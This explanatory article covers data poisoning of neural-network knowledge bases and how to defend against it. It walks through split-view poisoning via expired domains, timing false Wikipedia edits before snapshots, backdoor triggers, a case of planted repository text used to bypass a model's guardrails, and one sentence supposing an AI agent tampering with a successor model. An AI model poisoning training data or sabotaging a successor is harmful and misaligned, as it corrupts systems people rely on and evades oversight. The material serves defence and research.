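# Protecting the training of a neural-network knowledge base from tampering and data poisoning

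## How a neural network comes to hold a system's knowledge, and who can tamper with it

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an answer through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a network can have anywhere from a few hundred to the billions found in a large language model. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's answers fit a collection of examples. An information system can then consult the trained network for facts or decisions, such as which part of a machine has failed or what dose of a drug is usual. A network used this way, in place of a table of facts or a set of rules, is a neural-network knowledge base.

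Anyone who can change a neural network's training examples, training procedure or finished weights can change what it gives out as knowledge. The best-studied method is data poisoning, which means adding, changing or removing training records so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate their training data, once the duties for such systems apply, according to Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, an article in a Spanish regional daily.

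### Why nobody can simply delete a false entry

A classical knowledge base for diagnosing pumps might contain the rule "if the bearing is hotter than 90 °C and the vibration is rising, suspect the bearing." A technician who learns that the threshold should be 80 °C can open the file and change the number. If somebody has planted a false rule, a search will find it, and the change log, if there is one, shows who entered it. Deleting the rule may affect other rules that use its conclusion, but an engineer can trace those effects on paper.

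Now suppose the firm trains a network on ten thousand past repairs until it gives the same diagnoses. Each diagnosis depends on all the weights that the readings pass through, so no single line in the network contains the bearing rule. Many of the same weights also help diagnose a leaking seal, so overwriting some of them to correct one answer is liable to disturb others. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) draw a similar contrast in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced models. Developers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so a security tool can flag a changed line, whereas a poisoned training record leaves no obvious trace in the finished model.

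Vassilev and colleagues divide machine unlearning, the removal of a record's influence from a trained model, into exact and approximate methods. Exact methods retrain the model without the offending records, either from scratch or from a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights to cancel the records' influence, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues discuss unlearning as a privacy measure, for a person who wants their data out of a model. A defender with a poisoned model has the same task but, unlike the person asking for privacy, usually can't identify the records to remove.

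Developers train the largest models on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and Banerjee and Aarne note that it is difficult to trace a political bias back to particular examples or to remove it without making the model worse overall. Further training can suppress the overt bias while subtler patterns persist. A single false fact is narrower than a bias, so the comparison is loose, but the problem of tracing it is the same.

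### What training does with a record

In supervised learning each record pairs an input with a label, the answer that the network ought to give: a set of pump readings, say, with the label "worn bearing". For a language model the text supplies its own labels, because the task at each point is to predict the next token and the actual next token is the right answer. A loss function turns each miss into a number, large for a bad miss and near zero for a good answer. With n records, training looks for weights w that make the average loss small:

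L(w) = (loss on record 1 + loss on record 2 + … + loss on record n) / n

It does so in small steps. For each weight, the procedure calculates the gradient, the rate at which L would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little in the opposite direction: new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient). In practice, each step uses a small batch of records instead of all n, and a run repeats the step thousands or millions of times. Developers save checkpoints during the run so they can resume after a crash or compare stages of training.

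A record with a false label contributes its term to the average just as a correctly labeled record does, because the formula doesn't account for whether labels are true. The steps therefore work to reduce the loss on the false record too.

A classifier simple enough to do by hand makes the effect visible. It takes the mean of the readings labelled "normal", takes the mean of the readings labelled "fault", and puts its boundary at the midpoint. (The mean is the value with the smallest average squared distance to the readings, so this is training in the sense above, only with a solution that one can write down directly.) Ten "normal" readings average 1.0 and ten "fault" readings average 3.0, so the boundary is 2.0. An attacker adds two readings of 9.0 labelled "normal". The arithmetic becomes:

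- mean of "normal": (10 × 1.0 + 2 × 9.0) / 12 = 2.33
- boundary: (2.33 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.67

A reading of 2.5, which the classifier would have reported as a fault, now passes as normal.

All twenty honest records are still in the file. The classifier calls even the two readings that shifted it faults, because 9.0 lies above 2.67. An investigator who started from the wrong answer at 2.5 would find nothing in the classifier that pointed to 9.0. Honest data would also have produced 2.67 if normal readings happened to average 2.33. With the list of records, the repair is easy, because it only requires deleting the two readings and recomputing. This is exact unlearning, which is quick here because retraining takes only a moment's arithmetic.

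The two readings move the boundary so much because they are extreme, which also means a check on plausible values would catch them. An attacker could stay within the ordinary range by adding readings of 2.5 labelled "normal", but would need twenty of them just to raise the boundary to 2.5. Vassilev and colleagues report a similar trade-off for real attacks, in which cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it and less well against stealthy poison.

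Researchers have designed attacks on anomaly detectors that, like this toy model, compare readings with a central value. *Logic of deception in machine learning* (Grusho, Grusho and colleagues, 2024) also uses a deliberately simple model, whose learned features depend only on which kind of element predominates in the training sample. The paper constructs a way to poison the sample that produces hidden errors, which a signal activates. It argues that the model's simplicity makes its account of the causal logic of an attack on a complex system credible. That seems fair for the mechanism, but the simple model can't show how many bad records are needed to poison a large network, because a large network is not an average of its records. That number has to be found by experiment, and 250 documents were enough in one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite.

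### The pipeline, and who can reach each step

The training pipeline covers data collection, the training run, the released model, and its later updates. Different people can access different stages.

Anyone who publishes on the web may add to the data collected for training without breaking into anything, because developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, scrape much of their text and images from the web. Some contributors are openly hostile. Segre describes Nightshade, a tool that Chicago researchers presented in 2023. Artists use it to alter their images imperceptibly so that models confuse a dog with a cat. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, that the developers of the model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety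 guardrails. Outsiders mostly can't see what happens to their text, though, and they can't control whether it survives the developer's filters or has the effect they want.

A data supplier can tamper more reliably at the same step. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, warns that third-party data may contain false material, either by accident or on purpose. The damage can then spread from the first model to any other model built on it.

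Labelling involves annotators and sometimes outside software, and a dishonest annotator can swap labels. Preventing attackers from controlling the labels gives only limited protection. In malware detection, for example, outsiders submit files and antivirus tools label them. Vassilev and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker crafts only the inputs and the defender labels them. Clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned records than backdoors in which the attacker also controls the labels.

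Once the data are in storage, the people who can tamper with them are mostly insiders and intruders who have broken in. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about these people's access to post-training data, the smaller, mostly private datasets that developers use to shape a model's behaviour after the main training run. Someone with inside access can read the filtering code and write records that will pass it. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that companies vet these datasets less strictly than scraped web text, but they offer no measurements of this.

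Anyone who can alter the code used in training can also tamper with the model, even if the data is clean. This includes employees, the maintainers of an open-source library, and a cloud company that trains the model for its owner. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack that makes a model worse on chosen classes by manipulating only the randomness used in training. Banerjee and Aarne add that an AI agent with its own goals could tamper with a successor it helps to build. They thought that models at the time of writing probably lacked the ability to do this, but that this might change soon.

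At release, someone with access to the model file can replace the weights with a poisoned set, and a malicious publisher can offer a model that was compromised from the start. Customers cannot be sure that further training on clean data will fix such a model, because some backdoors survive it.

Ordinary users can influence the network again during later updates if the developer trains it on their messages or ratings. The best-documented real incidents happened at this stage. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, updated it from what users wrote to it, and took it down in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, until it misclassified the family. Vassilev and colleagues, who collect the three cases, consider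 poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. In each of these cases, continuous updating gave outsiders that control. The NSA therefore asks developers to handle user feedback under the same security standards as the original training data.

### What the attacker is after

The crudest aim is to make a model so much worse overall that people stop using it. This is also the easiest to notice, because accuracy and the other standard measures fall. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make the chatbots useless.

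An implanted fact is a false statement that the model gives as true to anyone who asks, while its other answers stay the same. The NIST taxonomy classifies this as targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call such poisoning notoriously challenging to defend against. A tester would discover a wrong dose for one drug, for example, only by asking about that drug and knowing the right answer, which helps explain the difficulty. By contrast, Banerjee and Aarne regard a broad political slant as easy to detect, since an evaluator need only ask the model political questions repeatedly.

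A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The earliest example, from 2017, was an image classifier whose training set included pictures with a small added patch and a changed label. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so testing it on inputs that lack the trigger won't reveal the backdoor, however many are used. The attack works only if the trigger appears in the input when the model is in use, as well as in the training data.

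### Two attacks that leave the weights alone

People often confuse poisoning with evasion, which needs different remedies. In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input to fool a model that has already been trained. In the pump example, where clean training data put the boundary at 2.0, an attacker could evade the classifier by tampering with a sensor so that a faulty machine reads 1.9. The boundary stays at 2.0, and the classifier gets the next accurate reading right. Retraining on cleaner data would not help, because the attacker did not alter the training data.

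In the other case, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a store of documents when a question comes in and gives the results to the model along with the question. A false document in that store produces false answers, but the store is an ordinary database, so an operator can find the document and delete it, much as in the classical knowledge base. The same is true of the notes that some assistants keep about past conversations. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, a false note can remain there for weeks before it affects an answer, although so far mostly security researchers have demonstrated this.

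The routes are easy to confuse from the outside. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* recounts how the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites, tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda, and how researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing its domains. A citation may only mean that the chatbot found the page in a live search, so it does not establish that the propaganda is in the weights. If an operator blocked the domains, the chatbot would stop retrieving those pages, but any propaganda in the weights would remain.

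### Hashes and signatures

Defences of a training pipeline often use cryptographic hashes, a tool from ordinary computer security. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit fingerprint whatever the file's size. Changing any bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. A developer who hashes a file of twenty pump readings on the day it arrives, and again before training, can therefore detect whether anyone has added two more readings in between. The recorded hash has to be stored where an attacker can't reach it, because an intruder who can replace both the file and its hash will pass the check.

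A digital signature deals with that weakness. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key vouched for exactly this file. NSA recommends signing the original data, having each person who revises them sign the revision, and keeping the whole history in a ledger where people can add entries but not alter old ones. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data. The same tools work on weights, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints as the most promising defence against a swapped model.

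Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the contents are true. If the supplier's file already held twenty-two readings when it arrived, two of them false, its hash will match at every later check and the supplier's signature will be valid. The NSA makes the same point about content credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from and who edited it. They help to establish authenticity but cannot by themselves show that the content is true. A hash taken on arrival protects the data in storage and on the way to the training run. To find errors introduced earlier, during collection or labelling, someone has to examine the records themselves.

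## A printing house that scores how far its knowledge base can be trusted

Fixing a printing press that smears or prints a colour too pale usually depends on an operator who has seen the fault before. *Protection of the Information System of the Printing Enterprise from Cyber Threats* (Durnyak, Shepita and Tupychak, 2023) proposes a system that stores this experience and can act on it automatically. The design has two checks, one on what the operators enter and another on what the trained network concludes.

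### Where the entries come from

The knowledge base fills in three stages. First, operators answer questions, so the system has something to work with before it has any data from the main machines. Second, the system monitors the running machines and records each failure, the action that followed and how well it worked. Third, several firms pool their databases in the cloud, in tables sorted by type of equipment. Two presses of the same model develop faults at different times, depending on materials and load, so the pooled records show more kinds of failure than one firm would see.

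In the survey, each operator describes a situation, the control action it requires and the expected result. Durnyak and colleagues convert the answers into numerical scores and sum the differences between the operators' scores. If the sum is below 0.5n, where n is apparently the number of operators, the system creates the entry and marks it as correct. Otherwise it marks the claims as untrustworthy and uses a simulated expert, a neural network trained on the operators' answers.

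If four operators answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum covers all six pairs of operators, the threshold is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

- Answers of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 differ by 0.6 in total, so the system accepts the entry.
- Answers of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 differ by 2.1, so the question goes to the simulated expert.
- Four answers of 0.1 differ by 0, so the system accepts the entry, even if the right value is 0.8.

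The rule measures agreement among operators. It can catch one careless or dishonest operator among honest ones, but it misses any error that the operators share, whether they colluded or all learned the job from the same bad manual.

The simulated expert is a feed-forward network, in which signals run one way from input to output. Durnyak and colleagues train it with the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a standard method for small networks. They use 70% of the records for training, 15% for validation (checking progress during training) and 15% for testing. The test records come from the same survey as the training records, so they can't expose a problem with the survey itself. If a tenth of the answers in the file are false, a random split will make about a tenth of the test answers false too, and a network that reproduces them will score better on the test. The simulated expert also can't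 serve as an independent check in a dispute, because its training data came from the people who are disagreeing.

The machine logs from the second stage are better evidence, because they show whether an action fixed the fault. Durnyak and colleagues don't describe using them to check the operators' claims, although this would be a natural addition. Somebody could also tamper with the logs. *Analysis of Cyber Security Threats of the Printing Enterprise* (Shepita, Tupychak and Shepita, 2023) models attacks on a printing house's control system, including those by an insider. It puts the relative risk of altered telemetry (the readings that machines send in) at about 0.02, compared with 0.45 for unauthorised control of a printing station. Those figures are based on experts' estimates of how strongly one event leads to another, not on counts of incidents.

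Pooling data exposes every member, because one compromised firm can put false records into the tables they all train on. Durnyak and colleagues propose no check on what members upload, though some training methods limit how much one contributor can change the result.

### How the trust score works

The printing house checks the network's conclusions with the trust score, which *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced for classifiers in general. Most classifiers report a confidence with each answer, but a higher confidence doesn't reliably mean the answer is more likely to be right. The trust score is computed from the labelled records closest to the new case and doesn't use the reported confidence.

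The procedure first filters the records. Within each class (all records labelled "worn roller", for example), it measures the distance from each record to its kth nearest neighbour in that class. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10. A long distance means that the record lies in a sparse region, where outliers tend to be, so the procedure drops the fraction α of the class with the longest distances. The documentation for Alibi, a software library that includes the trust score, gives an example with α at 5%. Jiang and colleagues chose α for each small dataset by trying several values on the training data, and skipped the filter on the large datasets to save computing time.

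When a new case arrives, the network predicts a class, and the procedure measures the distance from the case to the nearest remaining record of each class:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Suppose the network predicts that a worn roller caused a streak on the page. The nearest worn-roller record is 0.4 away, and the nearest record of any other fault is 1.0 away. The score is 1.0 / 0.4 = 2.5, so the system can accept the diagnosis. For a second streak, the network again predicts a worn roller, but the nearest worn-roller record is 0.9 away and a dirty-cylinder record is 0.6 away. The score is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67, so the system should warn the operator.

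Seldon's software guide *Trust Scores applied to MNIST* explains that a score of 1 means the two classes are equally near. That makes 1 a natural cut-off, but Jiang and colleagues don't set a cut-off, so a printing house would have to choose its own based on how much harm a wrong repair would do.

Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score distinguished right from wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did on five small datasets, with three kinds of classifier. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. They found little or no improvement on image datasets, where each record consists of many numbers, and they call the result on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, essentially negative. Seldon's guide therefore puts an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, in front of the score. In the guide,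 it reduces each image of a handwritten digit from 784 numbers to 64. Durnyak and colleagues call their version a "TrustScore auto encoder", probably for the same reason.

### What the experiment tested

Durnyak and colleagues trained a network on clean data. They then tested it on clean samples and on samples that they had altered with the fast gradient method, or FGM. FGM leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient to work out how to move each number in the input so that the loss rises. A setting called epsilon fixes the size of the move. (The paper's English speaks of "competitive" attacks and "attacks by competitors", where the authors evidently mean adversarial attacks. No rival printer comes into it.)

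Durnyak and colleagues mention both evasion and poisoning in their introduction, but their experiment covers only evasion, so it does not establish that the system resists poisoning. To test that, they would have to plant false records in the survey or the logs, retrain the network, recompute the trust scores from the same file and see whether the wrong answers get low scores.

The evasion test gave a favourable result, but the evidence is limited. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was higher with the trust score than with the network's own confidence, even when a high epsilon had badly corrupted the samples. The text does not state where the data came from, how many records there were or how much higher the precision was. It also calls the tested network a "CNN", which usually means a convolutional network, a type used mostly for images. The simulated expert is a network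 that learned from survey answers, so the tested network may not have held the printing house's knowledge.

Part of the gain also follows from how precision is defined. Samples that fail the check never reach the decision stage, so they can't count as errors. Durnyak and colleagues report that the system decided fewer cases as epsilon rose. Suppose a network diagnoses 100 faults and gets 80 right. The system sets aside the 40 cases with the lowest trust scores, which include 16 of the 20 errors. Of the 60 cases left, 56 are right, so precision rises from 80% to 93%. But the system now diagnoses only 56 faults correctly by itself instead of 80, and an operator must check the other 40 cases.

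That may be a good trade-off where a wrong correction would ruin a long print run. But an attacker who can disturb many sensor readings could halt the automatic system without causing a wrong diagnosis. This makes it hard to accept Durnyak and colleagues' claim that their design will ensure continuous production.

A fair comparison between two scores has to use the same number of decided cases for each. Seldon's guide compares, for instance, the 20% of cases with the highest trust scores with the 20% in which the classifier is most confident. On handwritten digits, precision was typically higher for the cases chosen by trust score. Durnyak and colleagues don't make clear whether they compared equal numbers of cases.

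### When false records lie close together

The density filter offers some protection against poisoning. A lone false "worn roller" record among the dirty-cylinder records has no close neighbours in its own class, so the filter will probably drop it. But if a dishonest operator gives the same false diagnosis for many similar faults, the records lie close to one another. Each then has a short distance to its tenth neighbour, and the filter keeps them.

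The second streak was 0.6 from the nearest dirty-cylinder record and 0.9 from the nearest worn-roller record. If a cluster of false worn-roller records now lies 0.1 away, the score for "worn roller" rises from 0.67 to 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The wrong diagnosis now has a higher score than the right one had for the first streak. The network doesn't correct the error, because it learned from the same false records and so gives the same wrong diagnosis. A larger α wouldn't reliably help either, because the filter removes the sparsest records first, and those may well be genuine records of rare faults.

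Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this weakness. One of their five filters removed records that lay far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, nearly the same rule as the trust score uses. They let the attacker add 3% poisoned data, and each filter discarded 5% of every class. A spam detector's error rate still rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, whichever filter was used. When they analysed one attack, they found that it would have done no more damage without the nearest-neighbour filter.

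The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. The classifiers were also mostly simple linear models, so the error rates don't apply to a printing house's network. The finding about the filter still applies, because the filter uses only the distances between records and works the same way whatever model is trained on the filtered data. Koh and colleagues add that such filters suit anomalies that arise independently, as random faults do, whereas an attacker can coordinate the false records.

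The proof behind the trust score has the same limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-separated classes, a high enough score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier for those data, and a low enough score means that it disagrees. The proof allows some of the records to be noise, as long as their share is below α, but it assumes that the records are random draws from one underlying source. If an attacker has shaped that source, the best possible classifier for the poisoned data is wrong about the poisoned cases, and a high score means only that the classifier agrees with it.

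A defender could reverse the filter and flag records whose neighbours are unusually close. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) tests this idea against an attack whose false records cluster near the centre of the class they imitate. One of its defences flags any record whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is too short. On two standard image datasets, it found every poisoned record and raised no false alarms. However, it was designed for that one attack, and a printing house would have trouble adopting it because a press that keeps failing in the same way also produces a tight cluster of records. Those records are honest and among the most useful in the knowledge base. Other ways of finding bad records don't depend on distance alone.

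Later scores in the same family also rely on neighbours. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines a case's neighbourhood with the classifier's output, and in an experiment on credit-card defaults the combined score was generally lower for misclassified cases. This helps with errors that don't come from tampering, but a cluster of false records in the training file could make both the neighbourhood and the classifier's output wrong.

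The trust score would be more useful against poisoning if the firm computed it from records other than the training data. Jiang and colleagues' method allows this, since it needs only a set of labelled examples. A printing house could set aside a few hundred faults whose causes its engineers had confirmed by taking the machine apart, and measure all distances to those. The second streak would then score 0.67 again, because the false cluster would be in the training file but not among the confirmed faults. The firm would need enough confirmed examples of every fault, including the rare ones, and would have to store them where neither the operators nor the other firms in the pool could change them.

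## Web datasets whose contents changed after they were listed

Developers who train image models often start from a list of web addresses and download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the list was compiled. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined whether an outsider could use that delay to put chosen material into a well-known dataset. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could change the data. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to do it and estimated how much data each could affect, without altering any.

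### What the buyer of an expired domain controls

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, is a list of more than five billion web addresses of pictures, each with a caption taken from the page where the picture appeared. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies would raise copyright and privacy problems. The maintainers therefore publish only the list, and each user downloads the pictures from whoever hosts them at the time.

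Domain names expire unless their owners keep paying to renew them. Once a name expires, anybody can buy it and serve any picture from the old addresses. The dataset still lists each address with its original caption, so a user who downloads the pictures after the sale gets the buyer's picture under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

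Researchers looked up every domain in ten web datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar was also offering it for sale. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of the images in LAION-400M and 0.10% of those in COYO-700M, which list about 400 million and 750 million images. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have been enough to control at least 0.01% of either dataset, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

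Older lists are more exposed. In PubFig, a list of celebrity photographs from 2010, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% for LAION-400M. But even a new list can be vulnerable. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, $1,000 was already enough to buy control of 0.1% of it. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the entries, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

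These changes matter because people still download the old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in that dataset, and when those pictures made up at least half of that address's requests. This rule excludes search engines and other crawlers, but they still counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a malicious owner of the domains could have poisoned.

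The buyer can't change the captions, but the attack can still work. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose existing captions suited the attack, and trained a model on the result. The model put the targeted picture in the attacker's chosen class 60% of the time. A thousand pictures are 0.00025% of that dataset, and $60 would buy far more. How much poisoned data a language model needs is a separate question.

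### Whether anyone has done it

Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed both owner and images since the dataset listing them was published. They began with Conceptual Captions 3M, an older list of 3.3 million images, because they had the original files. Of the domains hosting more than ten images, one had changed both. It belonged to a domain squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every image request.

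The researchers found no such domain in LAION-400M, but this search was weaker. The original files no longer existed, so they compared numerical summaries of the images, and they examined only a few thousand of the 5.6 million domains. About 183 million images had changed in some way by August 2022, so a small, careful attack could easily have gone unnoticed among the ordinary changes. The search also doesn't cover the years since.

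### False edits in an encyclopedia snapshot

The second attack does not require the attacker to buy anything. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers on the live site, so developers download a snapshot, a full copy that Wikimedia makes twice a month. Volunteers revert about half of all bad edits within five minutes, but any bad edit present when a page is copied stays in that snapshot.

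Wikipedia's snapshots were made by copying articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. An outsider could estimate when a page would be copied and make a false edit shortly before, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. They conservatively estimate that 6.5% of such edits would have stayed in the English snapshot. They based this on records of past edits and reversions because they thought it unethical to make test edits. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

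The 6.5% figure is more useful as the average chance that one well-timed edit survives into a snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. Rate limits and bans would stop an editor long before they poisoned that much. But an attacker who wants to implant a fact needs to edit only the few pages that state it, and can try again before the next snapshot if an edit fails.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from an Israeli security institute, mistakenly presents the LAION and Wikipedia work as real manipulation of those datasets. The researchers served no pictures and made no edits. Hershkovitz's other Wikipedia example is more worrying. The pro-Russian Pravda network has got its material into several language editions, and if nobody reverts those edits, developers may later collect them for training no matter when they were made.

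### A hash for every picture

Carlini and colleagues propose that dataset maintainers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image beside its URL. The user's software hashes each image it downloads and discards any that don't match the published hash. A domain's new owner can't produce a different image with the same hash, so the attack fails.

The hash check also rejects most of the images that nobody has tampered with. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the hash of the 2018 original. The other 1.8 million had changed, presumably almost all of them harmlessly. Websites re-encode images to save space, crop them, resize them or replace them with sharper versions, and all of these alter the hash. A user who enforced the check would keep a third of the original dataset.

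A perceptual hash is a fingerprint designed to still match after small changes of this kind, and COYO-700M comes with one. Using it would keep many of the 1.8 million pictures. But an attacker who has bought the domain can craft a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's, so the hash protects only against accidental changes.

A company that keeps its own copies of the pictures avoids much of the loss because it doesn't have to download them again. The copies will still change when its engineers crop or resize them for training. NSA recommends storing each altered version as a new entry and documenting the change. Anyone checking the provenance record can then see why the new hash differs from the old one.

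Published hashes protect a dataset only if downloaders check them. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already included hashes before the study, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, they found that only one of the six verified them. They therefore wrote a hash check, off by default, for img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

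### What the maintainers changed

Six of the datasets in the study, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, now have published SHA-256 hashes. But Carlini and colleagues note that three large datasets that came out after their study first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, were released without hashes.

LAION also used its image hashes to remove illegal content from LAION-5B. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that the dataset contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew it. Child-protection organisations supplied hashes of known illegal images. LAION compared these with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in March 2023 because of the poisoning study, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It released the cleaned version as Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). A provenance record can make a dataset repairable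 once someone else has identified what is wrong with it.

LAION refers to MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, while Carlini and colleagues mention SHA-256. Cryptographers have shown how to construct two different files with the same hash under either MD5 or SHA-1, which are older functions. This could help an attacker who prepares two pictures in advance, gets the harmless one listed and later swaps in the other. It does not help someone who buys an expired domain, because they have to match a picture that somebody else made. There is no good reason to use MD5 or SHA-1 for new datasets.

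People still build on these lists. The Hugging Face page for *laion/relaion2B-en-research-safe*, one part of the cleaned dataset, showed 4,269 downloads in a month. Users have to share their contact details before they can open the files.

### Making the snapshot harder to time

Frontrunning works because the attacker has to control a page for only a few minutes. Carlini and colleagues suggest two ways to lengthen that time.

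Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so they would usually remove a false edit made at a random moment in the day before the page was copied. This would protect an estimated 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90%, of articles. But the formula applies the average to every page, and editors watch obscure pages and small language editions much less closely. An attacker can also use several accounts to restore the edit after each reversion.

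The other option is to copy the pages, hold the snapshot for a day and correct it before release. Editors would catch 90% of bad edits in a day, compared with 50% in five minutes. Only corrections from trusted moderators should count during the wait, because otherwise an attacker could use it to delete true statements.

Both measures depend on a person noticing that an edit is false, so a subtle change that looks reasonable will get through however long the snapshot is delayed. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the study came out, but in May 2025 the NSA was still describing snapshots made twice a month at known times.

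### One fingerprint for the whole dataset

A hash for each picture does not protect the list itself. Anyone who can edit the list can change a caption or label, or replace both a picture's address and its hash. The developer could hash the whole list as one file, but a mismatch would not show which of the several hundred million lines had changed.

A Merkle tree gives the whole dataset one fingerprint and also lets us find the changed record. For example, suppose four pump records have readings of 0.8, 1.2, 3.0 and 3.1, with the first two labelled "normal" and the last two "fault". We can write the readings in tenths (8, 12, 30, 31) and the labels as 1 for "normal" and 2 for "fault".

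SHA-256 takes too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy hash of two numbers. It multiplies the first by 7 and the second by 3, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. For record 1, the hash is 7 × 8 + 3 × 1 = 59. The same rule combines the hashes of records 1 and 2 into a hash for that pair, then combines the hashes of the two pairs into the root. The last column of the table shows the same calculation after somebody changes the label of record 3 from "fault" to "normal".

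| Step | Honest labels | Record 3 relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of record 1 | 59 | 59 |
| Hash of record 2 | 87 | 87 |
| Hash of record 3 | 16 | 13 |
| Hash of record 4 | 23 | 23 |
| Hash of records 1 and 2 | 74 | 74 |
| Hash of records 3 and 4 | 81 | 60 |
| Root | 61 | 98 |

The dataset's owner signs the root, which is 61. Before training, the developer rebuilds the tree from the records and gets a root of 98, so the check fails. An attacker can also compute 98 but can't sign it without the owner's private key.

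To find the changed record, the developer works down from the root. The hash for records 1 and 2 is right, the one for records 3 and 4 is wrong, and one more comparison shows that record 3 has changed. Each step halves the number of records left to check, so finding a single changed record among 400 million takes about 29 steps. Somebody who holds only record 3 can also confirm that it belongs to the signed dataset, using two other numbers, 23 and 74, to recompute the root.

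The toy hash would be useless in practice. A reading of 5.9 with the label "normal" also gives 16, so an attacker could substitute that false record and leave the root at 61. SHA-256 doesn't have this weakness.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, builds this into a training pipeline for a network that recognises vehicles by their sound. The dataset contains about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, 84% of them cars and 2.7% trucks. Each record's hash covers its identifier, label, sound file and spectrogram (the picture of the sound that the network learns from). Every stage of the pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it, and the training program stops if the root doesn't match. Dahme suggests publishing the root in a log that only allows additions, so that even the owner can't quietly replace one version of the dataset with another.

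The signatures use a recent US standard, ML-DSA, because a large quantum computer could break the schemes commonly used today. An attacker with such a machine could forge old provenance records, which firms may need to rely on for a decade or more. The NSA also asks for quantum-resistant signatures.

To show why the checks are necessary, Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars and trained the network on the result. The network then misclassified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, on average over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks are so rare that misclassifying all of them can lower overall accuracy by only about 2.7 points. A developer who checks the accuracy for each class would see the problem at once.

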